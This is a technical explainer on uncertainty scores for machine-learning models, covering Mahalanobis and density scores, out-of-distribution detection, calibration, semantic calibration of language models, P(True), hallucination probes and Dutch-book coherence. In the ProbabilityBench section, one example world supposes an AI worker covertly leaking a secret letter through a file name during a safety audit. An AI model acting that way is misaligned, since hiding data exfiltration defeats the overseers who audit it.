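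Models can agree on an unfamiliar input even when the posterior is computed correctly. Grünefeld and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates two classes with a straight line. Far from the line, every plausible line gives the same label, so epistemic uncertainty is low however unfamiliar the input is. If the true boundary curves, all of those lines could give the wrong label there.

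## Distance from the training data

Models can agree on an unfamiliar input, so some scores ignore the answers and measure how unlike the training data the input is. This is different from uncertainty about the answer. A photograph of a keyboard on a desk may be typical of the training data and still have no single right label, and anyone who can add can easily find the sum of two ten-digit numbers, even if nobody has ever written that sum down.

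*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this difference on ImageNet, using human annotations of which photographs deserve more than one label. Classifiers were much less certain about these multi-label photographs than about other photographs of familiar classes. Scores based on the classifiers' outputs separated the multi-label photographs from photographs of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

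### Mahalanobis distance and density

Distance scores usually compare activations, because distances between raw inputs can be misleading. For example, shifting a photograph slightly can change nearly every pixel without changing what it shows. The most common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the training data vary in each direction. For a classifier, the calculation has four steps:

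1. Run the training examples through the network and record the activations *h* just before the last layer.
2. Calculate the mean activations μ for each class, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how activations vary around those means.
3. Run the new input through the network and calculate (*h* − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(*h* − μ) for each class.
4. Use the smallest of these squared distances as the score.

Suppose there is one class and two independent activations, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input that differs from the mean by 2 in only the first activation has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1. The same difference in only the second activation gives 2²/0.25 = 16, because training examples rarely fall that far from the mean in that activation.

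A density score measures how probable an input is under a distribution fitted to the training data or to the model's activations on that data, and low density is taken as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. If the distribution is a single Gaussian, the log density is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so the two scores rank inputs identically. Both need only one run of the model. But neither formula includes the answer, so it isn't obvious why either score should measure uncertainty about it.

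### When distance equals Bayesian uncertainty

Distance determines Bayesian uncertainty in a Gaussian process with one observation. A Gaussian process is a prior over functions, and its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are related. The squared-exponential kernel with a prior variance of 1 is exp(−*d*²/2ℓ²), where *d* is the distance between the inputs and ℓ is the length-scale. The function's values are nearly equal at inputs much less than a length-scale apart and nearly independent at inputs several length-scales apart.

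Suppose someone observes the function at one point, with a noise variance of 0.1. The observation reduces the variance elsewhere by the squared kernel value divided by 1 + 0.1, so the posterior variance at distance *d* is

1 − exp(−*d*²/ℓ²) / 1.1

| Distance from the observation | Variance, ℓ = 1 | Variance, ℓ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The observed value doesn't affect the variance, so ranking inputs by distance is the same as ranking them by Bayesian uncertainty. However, the uncertainty at a given distance depends on the prior. Doubling the length-scale, which means believing that the function varies half as fast, lowers the variance at distance 2 from 0.98 to 0.67. If someone believes that the function repeats every 24 hours, even the ranking changes, because an observation at noon today is more informative about noon tomorrow than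 about this evening.

With several observations, the distance to the nearest one no longer determines the variance. A second observation at the same point would lower the variance there from 0.09 to 0.05 without changing any distance.

Developers often estimate the prior's settings from the training data, which can remove the uncertainty far from that data. Grefsrud and colleagues trained a Gaussian process classifier on two classes with identical distributions, so the right prediction was 50% everywhere. As the training data grew, the fitted prior variance shrank towards zero and the classifier reported almost no uncertainty anywhere. Low uncertainty was reasonable near the data, but the data gave no evidence about distant inputs. When the classes had different distributions, the classifier reported high uncertainty far from the data.

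### Why ReLU networks stay confident

In the same tests with different classes, most neural networks, including ensembles and networks with dropout, gave one class a probability near 1 far from the data and showed almost no uncertainty. These networks used ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, explain this behaviour by following an input as one of its features grows without limit and the others stay fixed:

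1. A ReLU network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of convex regions. Within each region, its raw outputs are linear functions of the input.
2. As the feature grows, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves.
3. Each raw output then rises or falls at a constant rate, towards plus or minus infinity.
4. The softmax turns these outputs into probabilities that settle at fixed values. If every class has a different rate, the class with the highest rate approaches a probability of 1.

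For example, suppose the raw outputs for two classes are 0.5*x* and 0.2*x* + 1. The first class has a probability of 0.88 at *x* = 10 and more than 0.999999 at *x* = 50, even if the training data had no *x* above 5.

Ulmer and Cinà prove that the entropy, variance and mutual information of an ensemble also settle at fixed values, because each member's prediction does. These values can be high. If half the members settle on one class and half on another, the mutual information stays at 0.69 however far the input moves. For ensembles, the theorem therefore shows only that the scores stop changing with distance, not that the ensemble becomes overconfident.

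The proof assumes that, in the final region, every raw output depends on every feature, and that this holds for each member of an ensemble. A decision boundary parallel to the direction of movement breaks the assumption. In one of the paper's two-dimensional examples, the assumption failed for about 6% of the plotted points.

A laboratory measurement can be extremely large, but a pixel has a maximum brightness and words don't lie on a numerical scale. Ulmer and Cinà leave discrete inputs, such as words, to future work, along with GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that is common in language models. So their theorem can't be applied directly to a chatbot's answers.

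Confident extrapolation can also be correct. In one of Grefsrud and colleagues' two datasets, the neural networks' probabilities almost matched the true ones in the sparse outer region, while the Gaussian process's probabilities stayed too close to 50%. The networks' way of extrapolating happened to suit that dataset but not the other.

### What out-of-distribution detectors detect

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An example is a photograph of an object that a classifier has no label for. Most detectors of such inputs use either the classifier's activations or its outputs. Li and colleagues argue that these detectors test for the wrong things, either unusual activations or uncertainty about which familiar label to choose.

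In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then shown dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs, so the activations for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

No formula for distance can recover information that the activations have lost. To estimate how much information larger models lose, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using their activations. A real detector wouldn't have the unfamiliar images to train on. Even with activations from the largest vision model, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 95% on a difficult set of new classes. They call this error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier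 might have done better.

Irrelevant activations also make distance scores worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. For four ImageNet models, keeping only the most useful directions in the activations raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for detecting one kind of unfamiliar image made other kinds harder to detect, so developers would need to know in advance which kind they wanted to detect.

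Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty doesn't solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs either. With unlimited familiar data, the posterior collapses to one setting of the parameters and the mutual information falls to zero, even for unfamiliar inputs. When they tested an approximate Bayesian last layer, more training data made detection worse.

This argument applies to models whose parameters the familiar data can fully determine. In the Gaussian process above, even unlimited observations at one point would leave a variance of 0.63 one length-scale away.

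Density scores have a different problem, which Li and colleagues illustrate with two bell curves. Familiar inputs have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones a mean of 2, both with a variance of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 are equally far from the familiar mean, so they get the same density score. But if both kinds of input are equally common, Bayes' rule says the probability of being unfamiliar is 88% for 2 and only 0.2% for −2.

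A perfect density model would have an AUROC of 0.86 here, while ranking inputs from low to high would achieve 0.92. But nobody would know to choose that ranking without knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie.

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector wouldn't show whether a classifier's answer is right. A scan from a new hospital is out of distribution, but a good classifier may still read it correctly. In Li and colleagues' tests, training a classifier to be uncertain about unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10%.

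*On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar gap between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting errors. The paper tests networks designed to give different inputs different activations. Some of these networks use a Gaussian process as the last layer. The networks detected unfamiliar images well, but many of their scores predicted accuracy poorly when the images were corrupted or the conditions changed.

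### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* when an algorithm that sees only familiar examples can learn to detect unfamiliar ones. They call detection learnable if the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest that any detector of the chosen type could achieve as it sees more examples. The same algorithm must do this for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration.

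If those pairs of distributions include every possible overlap, no algorithm can succeed. When an input could have come from either distribution, the best decision depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are, which can't be learned from familiar examples.

Even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap, the training examples may not show which kind a new input is. Suppose every training example lies between 0 and 1, and the next input is 1.2. The examples are consistent with it being either a rare familiar input or an unfamiliar one. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, without overlap, detectors built from standard fully connected networks can learn to tell the two apart only if the number of possible inputs is finite. The paper also identifies more restricted settings in which detection is learnable, but concludes that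 nobody should expect one algorithm to work in every setting.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) obtains more positive results by making further assumptions. One is that every unfamiliar input lies more than some distance τ from every familiar one. Its general procedure accepts any input within τ of a training example and rejects everything else. The procedure never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

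This procedure is a simple distance score with a guarantee, but it requires knowing τ, which can't be estimated from familiar examples. Like the length-scale of a Gaussian process, τ is an assumption that determines what a given distance means. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data and the usual benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind.

### Distance scores for language models

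Researchers can't directly measure how familiar a question is to a language model without the model's training data. In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) therefore used RedPajama models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, whose training data are public. They indexed 1.3 trillion tokens of this data and counted how often short phrases from each question and answer appeared.

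The frequency of a question's phrases predicted correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.6 on general-knowledge questions, but had no measurable relationship with correctness on questions about a supplied passage. The answer's average token probability was consistently a better predictor. Adding phrase counts to it improved accuracy at spotting wrong answers by only one or two percentage points on two of the three question sets. The gain was larger on the third, but results there varied widely between runs.

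There are theoretical reasons to expect some connection between rarity and error. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), a model's rate of hallucination after pretraining should be at least the share of training facts that appear only once. For example, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. But this bound is based on facts, whereas Zhang and colleagues counted phrases, and a question about a rare fact, such as an obscure person's birthday, can consist almost entirely of common phrases.

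When the training data are unavailable, researchers can measure distance from a smaller reference set. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on eleven datasets. They rated each uncertainty score by how much rejecting the most uncertain answers improved the quality of the rest, on a scale where 0 is random rejection and 1 is the best possible. Mahalanobis distances based on activations averaged over a whole text mostly scored near or below zero.

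They got much better results by measuring the distance for each token, using only good answers as the reference set, and training a linear regression to combine distances from different layers with the answer's probability. For Llama, this raised the result on a multiple-choice exam from 0.41 with probability alone to 0.82, but on TriviaQA only from 0.69 to 0.70.

The improved score measures how much a new answer resembles those in its reference set, which someone has already judged to be good, rather than how unfamiliar the answer is. The regression also learns from marked answers, as a probe does, so the result depends on which answers the developers marked. On TruthfulQA, the score reached 0.35 when the regression had trained on that dataset but only 0.12 when it had trained on the others, below the 0.28 from probability alone. Another way of combining distance with probability had the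 best average rank on unfamiliar datasets.

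## Confidence as a forecast of being right

The regression that improved those distance scores learned from graded answers, so its output is close to a forecast of whether an answer is correct. An uncertainty score can also be defined directly as the probability that the answer is correct, which researchers usually call the confidence.

A system can use a forecast of this kind directly to decide when to answer, which it can't do with an entropy of 1.03. Suppose the penalty is 1 for declining to answer and 4 for a wrong answer. At 75% confidence, the expected penalty for answering is 4 × 0.25 = 1, the same as for declining, so the system should answer whenever its confidence is above 75%.

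### Calibration belongs to a population

A single answer can't show whether 70% was the right confidence, because the answer is simply correct or incorrect. Only a collection of answers can. Suppose a model faces 500 easy questions, of which it gets 90% right, and 500 hard ones, of which it gets 50% right. Three forecasters predict its success:

| Forecaster | Confidence, easy | Confidence, hard | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
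|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Informed | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 99% | 90% | 0.245 | 0.74 | 0.25 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A constant forecast can be calibrated, but it cannot rank answers. The overconfident forecaster ranks answers as well as the informed one, but its confidence is far higher than its accuracy.

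The Brier score reflects both faults. It equals the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, plus the average of *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the accuracy at each level of confidence. For the overconfident forecaster, these terms are 0.08 and 0.17. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) calls this kind of split the calibration-refinement decomposition. Anyone with enough marked answers can remove the 0.08 by relabelling 99% as 90% and 90% as 50%, but relabelling can't help the base-rate forecaster, who gives every question the same confidence.

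A forecaster can also lose calibration when the questions change. If all the new questions are hard, the base-rate forecaster is overconfident by 20 points, even though its method hasn't changed.

Even the informed forecaster can be badly wrong about recognizable groups of questions. Suppose half the hard questions are about history, where the model is right 80% of the time, and half are about law, where it is right 20% of the time. A confidence of 50% is calibrated across the hard questions but 30 points too low for history and 30 points too high for law. The resulting loss is called grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) found substantial variation of this kind in image and language models, even after recalibration. In one image model, the grouping loss was larger than the loss from miscalibration.

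A question about the law in 1850 belongs to the class of legal questions, the class of questions about the 19th century and many others, and the model may have a different success rate on each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Calibration uses only the class of questions that received the same confidence.

### Calibration as the absence of an easy improvement

A loss is proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected value by reporting the true probability, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Log loss and squared error are both proper. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof that, for any strictly proper loss, a forecaster is perfectly calibrated if and only if no fixed rule for replacing each forecast value with another would lower the average loss.

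If 70% of the cases with a forecast of 70% turn out positive, any other single forecast for that group gives a higher average log loss. If only 60% turn out positive, replacing 70% with 60% lowers the average log loss from 0.696 to 0.673.

A calibrated forecaster can still be far from the truth, since the theorem rules out only improvements that use the forecast alone. Training on a proper loss doesn't guarantee calibration. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with two equally common classes, the first spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the second from −1 to 3. The correct probability of the second class is 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can produce only a smooth S-shaped curve, so it is miscalibrated even at its lowest possible log loss. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but its loss would be higher.

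Błasiok and colleagues prove that a forecaster is close to calibrated exactly when gradually relabelling its probabilities can barely reduce its loss. A deep network could do this relabelling with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that large networks are often calibrated because training has already found such simple improvements. This explanation applies only if low training loss carries over to new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly but had a higher loss on new images, and they were often overconfident.

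Calibration doesn't prevent a language model from producing falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives a lower bound on hallucination that applies even to a base model trained on error-free text, and the bound is tightest when one measure of miscalibration is near zero. If the training data contain no pattern that reveals someone's birthday, a calibrated model has to spread its probability over many dates, nearly all of them wrong. It could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor model of its training text. The measure is also zero for a model that has learned nothing and gives every possible text equal probability.

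### From sampled answers to a confidence

In a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token for each option can serve as the confidence. Open questions have no such token, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore calculate a confidence from samples:

1. Put five example questions and answers in the prompt, and sample 50 answers to the new question at temperature 1.
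2. Assign each answer to a class with a collapsing function, *B*. For most of the mathematics problems, *B* extracts the final result. For other questions, a second language model reduces each answer to a short form and groups the forms that agree.
3. Take the share of the largest class as the confidence. If 35 answers are Paris, 10 are Rome and 5 are Berlin, the confidence is 70%.
4. Mark the largest class right or wrong.

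This uses the same kind of grouping as semantic entropy, but the result can be compared directly with how often the answer is right. The model is semantically calibrated if the largest class is right on about 70% of the questions where confidence is 70%, and likewise at other confidence levels.

Training a base model minimizes the log loss on each token and never groups answers by meaning, so it isn't obvious why the model should have this property. Nakkiran and colleagues propose a three-step explanation and fully prove one of the steps.

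**The proved step** extends the relabelling argument to text. Suppose a model has 70% confidence in its largest class on many questions, but that class is right on only 60% of them. Multiplying the probability of every answer in the class by 0.643 and rescaling lowers the confidence to 60%. Answers in the same class keep their relative probabilities, so the average log loss over whole answers falls by 0.023, as in the earlier example. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that, for any *B*, a model's confidence in its largest class is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers the log loss.

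The assumption about training is that it has already found every easily learned improvement to a base model. An earlier theorem supports a weaker claim. If a small network can make a certain set of adjustments, then the network with the lowest loss among slightly larger ones has almost nothing to gain from them. Nobody has proved this for language models as developers train them in practice.

**The remaining step** is to show when the adjustment is easy to learn. A language model produces one token at a time, so it has to adjust the first token before the answer exists. Let *g* be the probability that the finished answer will fall in the largest class if a particular token comes next. The adjustment multiplies that token's probability by

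0.643*g* + (1 − *g*)

and then rescales. A token that always leads to Paris has its probability multiplied by 0.643, while one that leads there half the time has it multiplied by 0.82. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small circuit can calculate the new token probabilities if *g* is available at each step. This shows that such a model could represent the adjustment simply, but not that training would find it.

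Together, the steps suggest the hypothesis that a base model should be semantically calibrated on questions like those in its training data if it can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed over the classes. Researchers can test this condition without grading any answers, because the model doesn't have to predict which answer is right.

### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues draw three predictions from the hypothesis:

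- Base models should be calibrated when they answer directly.
- Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning can break calibration, because it rewards preferred answers instead of minimizing a proper loss.
- Chain-of-thought reasoning can break calibration, because a model often can't predict its final answer before working through the problem.

They tested models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, in more than 650 experiments. Two datasets contained mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). They prompted the models to give a short answer, a full sentence or, for mathematics only, reasoning followed by an answer.

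Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the experiments where they answered without reasoning, whether in a word or a sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. A small model can be wrong on most questions and still be calibrated if its answers vary enough to make its confidence low.

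Many of the instruction-tuned models were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B to see which kind of training was responsible. The base model and a version trained to imitate example responses, both trained with log loss, were better calibrated. The third version, trained by direct preference optimization on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse. This result fits the theory but covers only one family of models. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration after preference training, but it doesn't say that such training must break calibration.

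Base models became underconfident on mathematics when they reasoned. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached other answers. If 60% of samples give the most common answer and that answer is right 95% of the time, the confidence is 35 percentage points too low. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

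Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the proposed cause. They trained small add-on modules for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from a GSM8K question alone. Calibration was worse where these predictions were poor, as the hypothesis implies. However, the predictions were poor mainly when the models used reasoning, so anything else that reasoning changes could also explain the pattern.

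The results may not extend to other kinds of text. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory would be consistent with miscalibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions about misconceptions differ from most of the training data. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested whether a model's entropy over long passages matches its log loss on human text. As the passages grew longer, entropy per step rose and the text got worse. Larger models accumulated this error about as fast as smaller ones.

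### Calibration after instruction tuning

Most people use instruction-tuned models, so calibration in base models is of limited practical help. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six models before and after tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They used the probabilities of all four options, and separately asked for P(True) on each option. The expected calibration errors, with the tuned models in their usual chat format, were:

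| Model | Option probability, base | Option probability, tuned | P(True), base | P(True), tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.191 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.109 | 0.027 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.242 | 0.164 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.137 | 0.133 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.421 | 0.021 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.245 | 0.043 | 0.318 |

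Tuning increased the calibration error in every case, although it also made the models more accurate. The base version of Gemma 3 4B had the lowest error in the table, 0.021, but its forecasts were about as good as giving every option 25%. Because one option in four is right, that constant forecast would also be well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.1875. The model's Brier score was 0.188.

Rescaling a tuned model's probabilities can sometimes restore its calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that a model tuned with human feedback seemed badly miscalibrated, but raising its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. They warned that more intensive tuning might cause distortions that no temperature could remove. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a possible example,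 in which many tuned models put nearly all their probability on one option for every question. Their confidence is then almost constant, so it barely separates right answers from wrong ones.

Choosing the temperature normally requires answers marked right or wrong. *SupportCal* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the tuned model's base version as a reference. It gives less weight to questions on which the two versions disagree, unless the base version and other pretrained models support the tuned model's answer. The method can only be as good as the base models' calibration on those questions.

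### Self-evaluation and probes

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Kadavath and colleagues tested it on base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 examples made it reasonably calibrated but improved AUROC less. The examples seem to have mainly adjusted the probabilities to better match how often answers were correct, and did less to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

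Showing the model five of its own samples before it judged one of them also helped, especially for short answers. P(True) can then reflect how much the answers vary, as semantic entropy does, but it can also be higher for a minority answer.

P(True) depends partly on things unrelated to whether the answer is true, such as who appears to have written it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented the same answer either as the model's own response or as part of the user's message. The tuned models' P(True) was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own. Moving the answer to the user's message reduced the calibration error by about 10 points.

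Kadavath and colleagues also trained a forecaster directly. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers and counted how many were right. A question with 20 right answers entered the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". They then added an output to the model and trained the model with log loss to predict the label from the question. The score, P(IK), was very well calibrated on new trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.86. The relabelling theorem would suggest good calibration on similar questions, since log loss is proper.

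P(IK) estimates the chance that a model will answer correctly, which isn't the same as whether it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picked numbers from that range at random would be right about three-quarters of the time, so a P(IK) of 75% would be accurate even if the model didn't know what "composite" means.

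Probes usually leave the model itself unchanged. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used one to flag invented names, dates and citations as a model writes. For each token, the probe takes the activations *h* from a late layer and computes

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *h* + *b*)))

where training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. The labels came from Claude 4 Sonnet, which searched the web for evidence about each name or date. On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy. On trivia, the figures were 0.95 and 0.81.

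A probe learns to predict its labels, including their errors. When Obeso and colleagues inserted known errors into passages from Wikipedia, the labelling system caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. If 20% of the items in a text were false and these rates applied, the system would label about 29% of items as false (0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.16). A probe perfectly calibrated to those labels would then give items an average 29% probability of being false. More training data labelled the same way wouldn't correct the overestimate.

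It is also unclear whose uncertainty a probe measures. Obeso and colleagues tested probes that came with small add-on modules for the model. When they ran one model's probe on text that another model had written, the AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its value on the first model's own text. The probe can't have been detecting doubt inside the model that wrote the text, because it had no access to that model's activations. It may instead have learned which kinds of statement tend to be false, which is useful for a forecast but is little evidence of what a particular model has failed to learn. Kadavath and colleagues did find some sign of self-knowledge in two models of similar ability, each of which was somewhat better at predicting its own success than at predicting the other's.

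### Worlds with known probabilities

All these tests compare confidence with whether each answer was right, so they can't check the probability for any single case. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) does this by simulating worlds with exactly known probabilities. A rule determines each outcome from a set of factors, and the model reads a short memo that omits some of them. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden possibilities that fit the memo gives the exact probability of the outcome.

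One world concerns a safety audit. An AI worker may have leaked a secret letter by placing it at a certain position in a file name, and the prior probability of a leak is 1/2. The memo narrows the secret letter down to a range of *m* letters. After a leak, the letter at that position is certain to be in the range. Otherwise it is random and falls in the range with probability *m*/26. If it is in the range, Bayes' rule gives

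P(leak) = 1 / (1 + *m*/26) = 26 / (26 + *m*)

or 76% for a range of eight letters. If it is outside the range, the probability is zero. The memo doesn't reveal which position matters, so the model has to work this out from examples. The other two worlds are about whether a paper will be accepted and whether a company will default on its debts.

Dai and colleagues tested eight generative models and eight "decision models", which are built to return a probability directly. Each model saw 25 memos with their outcomes and then gave probabilities for the outcomes of new memos. They measured error as the KL divergence from the exact probabilities. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence for peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. The decision models were generally cheaper, and more expensive models didn't consistently give better probabilities.

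More examples didn't always help. In the peer-review world, going from no examples to 50 lowered the divergence of Jev, a decision model, from 0.25 to 0.20, but raised that of GPT-5.6 Luna from 0.20 to 0.41. The published entropies imply a divergence of about 0.36 for a forecaster who hadn't read the memos and gave every paper the overall acceptance rate of 24%. That forecaster would be perfectly calibrated, and its probabilities would be closer to the truth on average than Luna's were with 50 examples.

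The known probabilities can also be used to test measures of calibration. Dai and colleagues examined an estimator of multicalibration error, which is the largest gap between forecasts and outcomes across many groups of cases. When they applied it to the exact probabilities, whose real error is zero, the estimate was positive at every sample size they tried, although it shrank as the sample grew. This happens because of chance variation. If 100 answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the number right will typically differ from 70 by about four. The estimator takes the absolute size of such gaps, so they can't cancel out, and then uses the largest.

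Expected calibration error also averages absolute gaps, so it has a similar bias when each bin contains few answers. On a small test, an error of 0.03 may be no worse than a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get. Dai and colleagues found a related problem with two standard estimators of the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve. The estimates were often too high, even with 4,000 cases.

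Low divergence is hard to achieve in these worlds because the exact probabilities assume full knowledge of the rules. Even an ideal Bayesian who had seen only 25 memos would not match them. The divergence therefore reflects both poor reasoning and justified ignorance of the rules. The memos also follow fixed templates, so the ranking of models may not hold for ordinary documents.

### How calibrated confidence compares with Bayesian probability

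Calibrated confidence and Bayesian probability can be the same number. If someone knows only whether a question is easy or hard and how often the model has been right on each kind, the informed forecaster's 90% and 50% are the correct Bayesian predictions. Either number can be used in the rule for when to answer. The average loss over many questions will be as expected if the confidence is calibrated or, when the Bayesian probability is used, if its prior is right.

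A Bayesian has to take all the available evidence into account, but a forecaster can be calibrated without doing so. Suppose a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly, but only 20% of the hard questions about law. A Bayesian who knows these rates and learns that a hard question is about law must lower the probability of a correct answer to 20%, whereas a forecaster who stays at 50% is still calibrated across the hard questions.

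Calibrated confidence also doesn't determine how much a forecast should change when new evidence arrives. In the earlier example of two coins, 50% is a calibrated forecast for both the new coin and the tested one, if new coins come from a population whose chances of heads are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One more head should raise the forecast far more for the new coin. The posterior determines the size of each update, which can't be worked out from the 50% alone. For the same reason, confidence alone can't show whether looking something up would help.

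Bayesian probabilities aren't guaranteed to match frequencies when the hypotheses are wrong. The earlier forecaster was 99% confident of heads, but the coin's true rate was 60%. Anyone with a long record of the tosses could relabel the 99% as 60%, which would cut the average log loss from 1.85 to 0.67. The new number would be calibrated, but it wouldn't follow from the forecaster's own beliefs, and it would stay calibrated only for coins with the same chance of heads.

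## Whether a score expresses a degree of belief

A calibrated number can come from a table of past results without being anyone's belief. But researchers often describe a score as the model's own confidence, which treats the score as a measurement of a credence, the philosophers' word for a degree of belief.

### What makes a number a credence

In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti tied credences to betting. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) gives the example of someone with a credence of 0.6 in a claim. They should accept a bet that wins €4 if the claim is true and loses €6 if it is false, because 0.6 × 4 = 0.4 × 6, but they should refuse any worse odds. On this view, credences have to meet three requirements:

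- They obey the probability axioms. For example, the credences in rain and in no rain add up to one.
- They guide choice, together with how much the person values each outcome.
- They change by conditioning. After learning *E*, a person's new credence in *H* is their old credence in *H* given *E*, which Bayes' rule supplies.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look fair by a person's credences but together lose that person money whatever happens. De Finetti proved that, for a finite collection of events, credences fit some probability distribution if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

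In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) built a Dutch book from a language model's answers. They asked the model, in separate conversations, how likely a stock's next-day return was to fall in various ranges, measured in standard deviations. The model gave 40.00% for −1 to 0, 38.33% for 0 to 1, and 81.67% for −1 to 1. The last range combines the other two, so its probability should have been the sum of theirs, 78.33%.

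Suppose a ticket pays $100 if its event happens, and the model trades tickets at its own probabilities. A bettor buys tickets on the two narrow ranges for $40.00 and $38.33, and sells the model a ticket on the wide range for $81.67:

| Return | Bettor collects | Bettor pays out | Bettor's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| 0 to 1 | $100 | $100 | $3.34 |
| Anything else | $0 | $0 | $3.34 |

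*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) points out that the dollar amount means little by itself, since multiplying every stake multiplies the loss. Andrews and Sarkar therefore divide the profit by the total stake of $300, which gives 0.011. They show that the largest such profit equals the distance to the nearest coherent set of probabilities. Here, lowering the 81.67% by 1.1 percentage points and raising the other two by 1.1 points each would make the three consistent.

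Coherence doesn't require accuracy. A forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly coherent.

### Three candidates for a model's credence

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) examine three numbers that researchers treat as a model's credence. Their example is the claim that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

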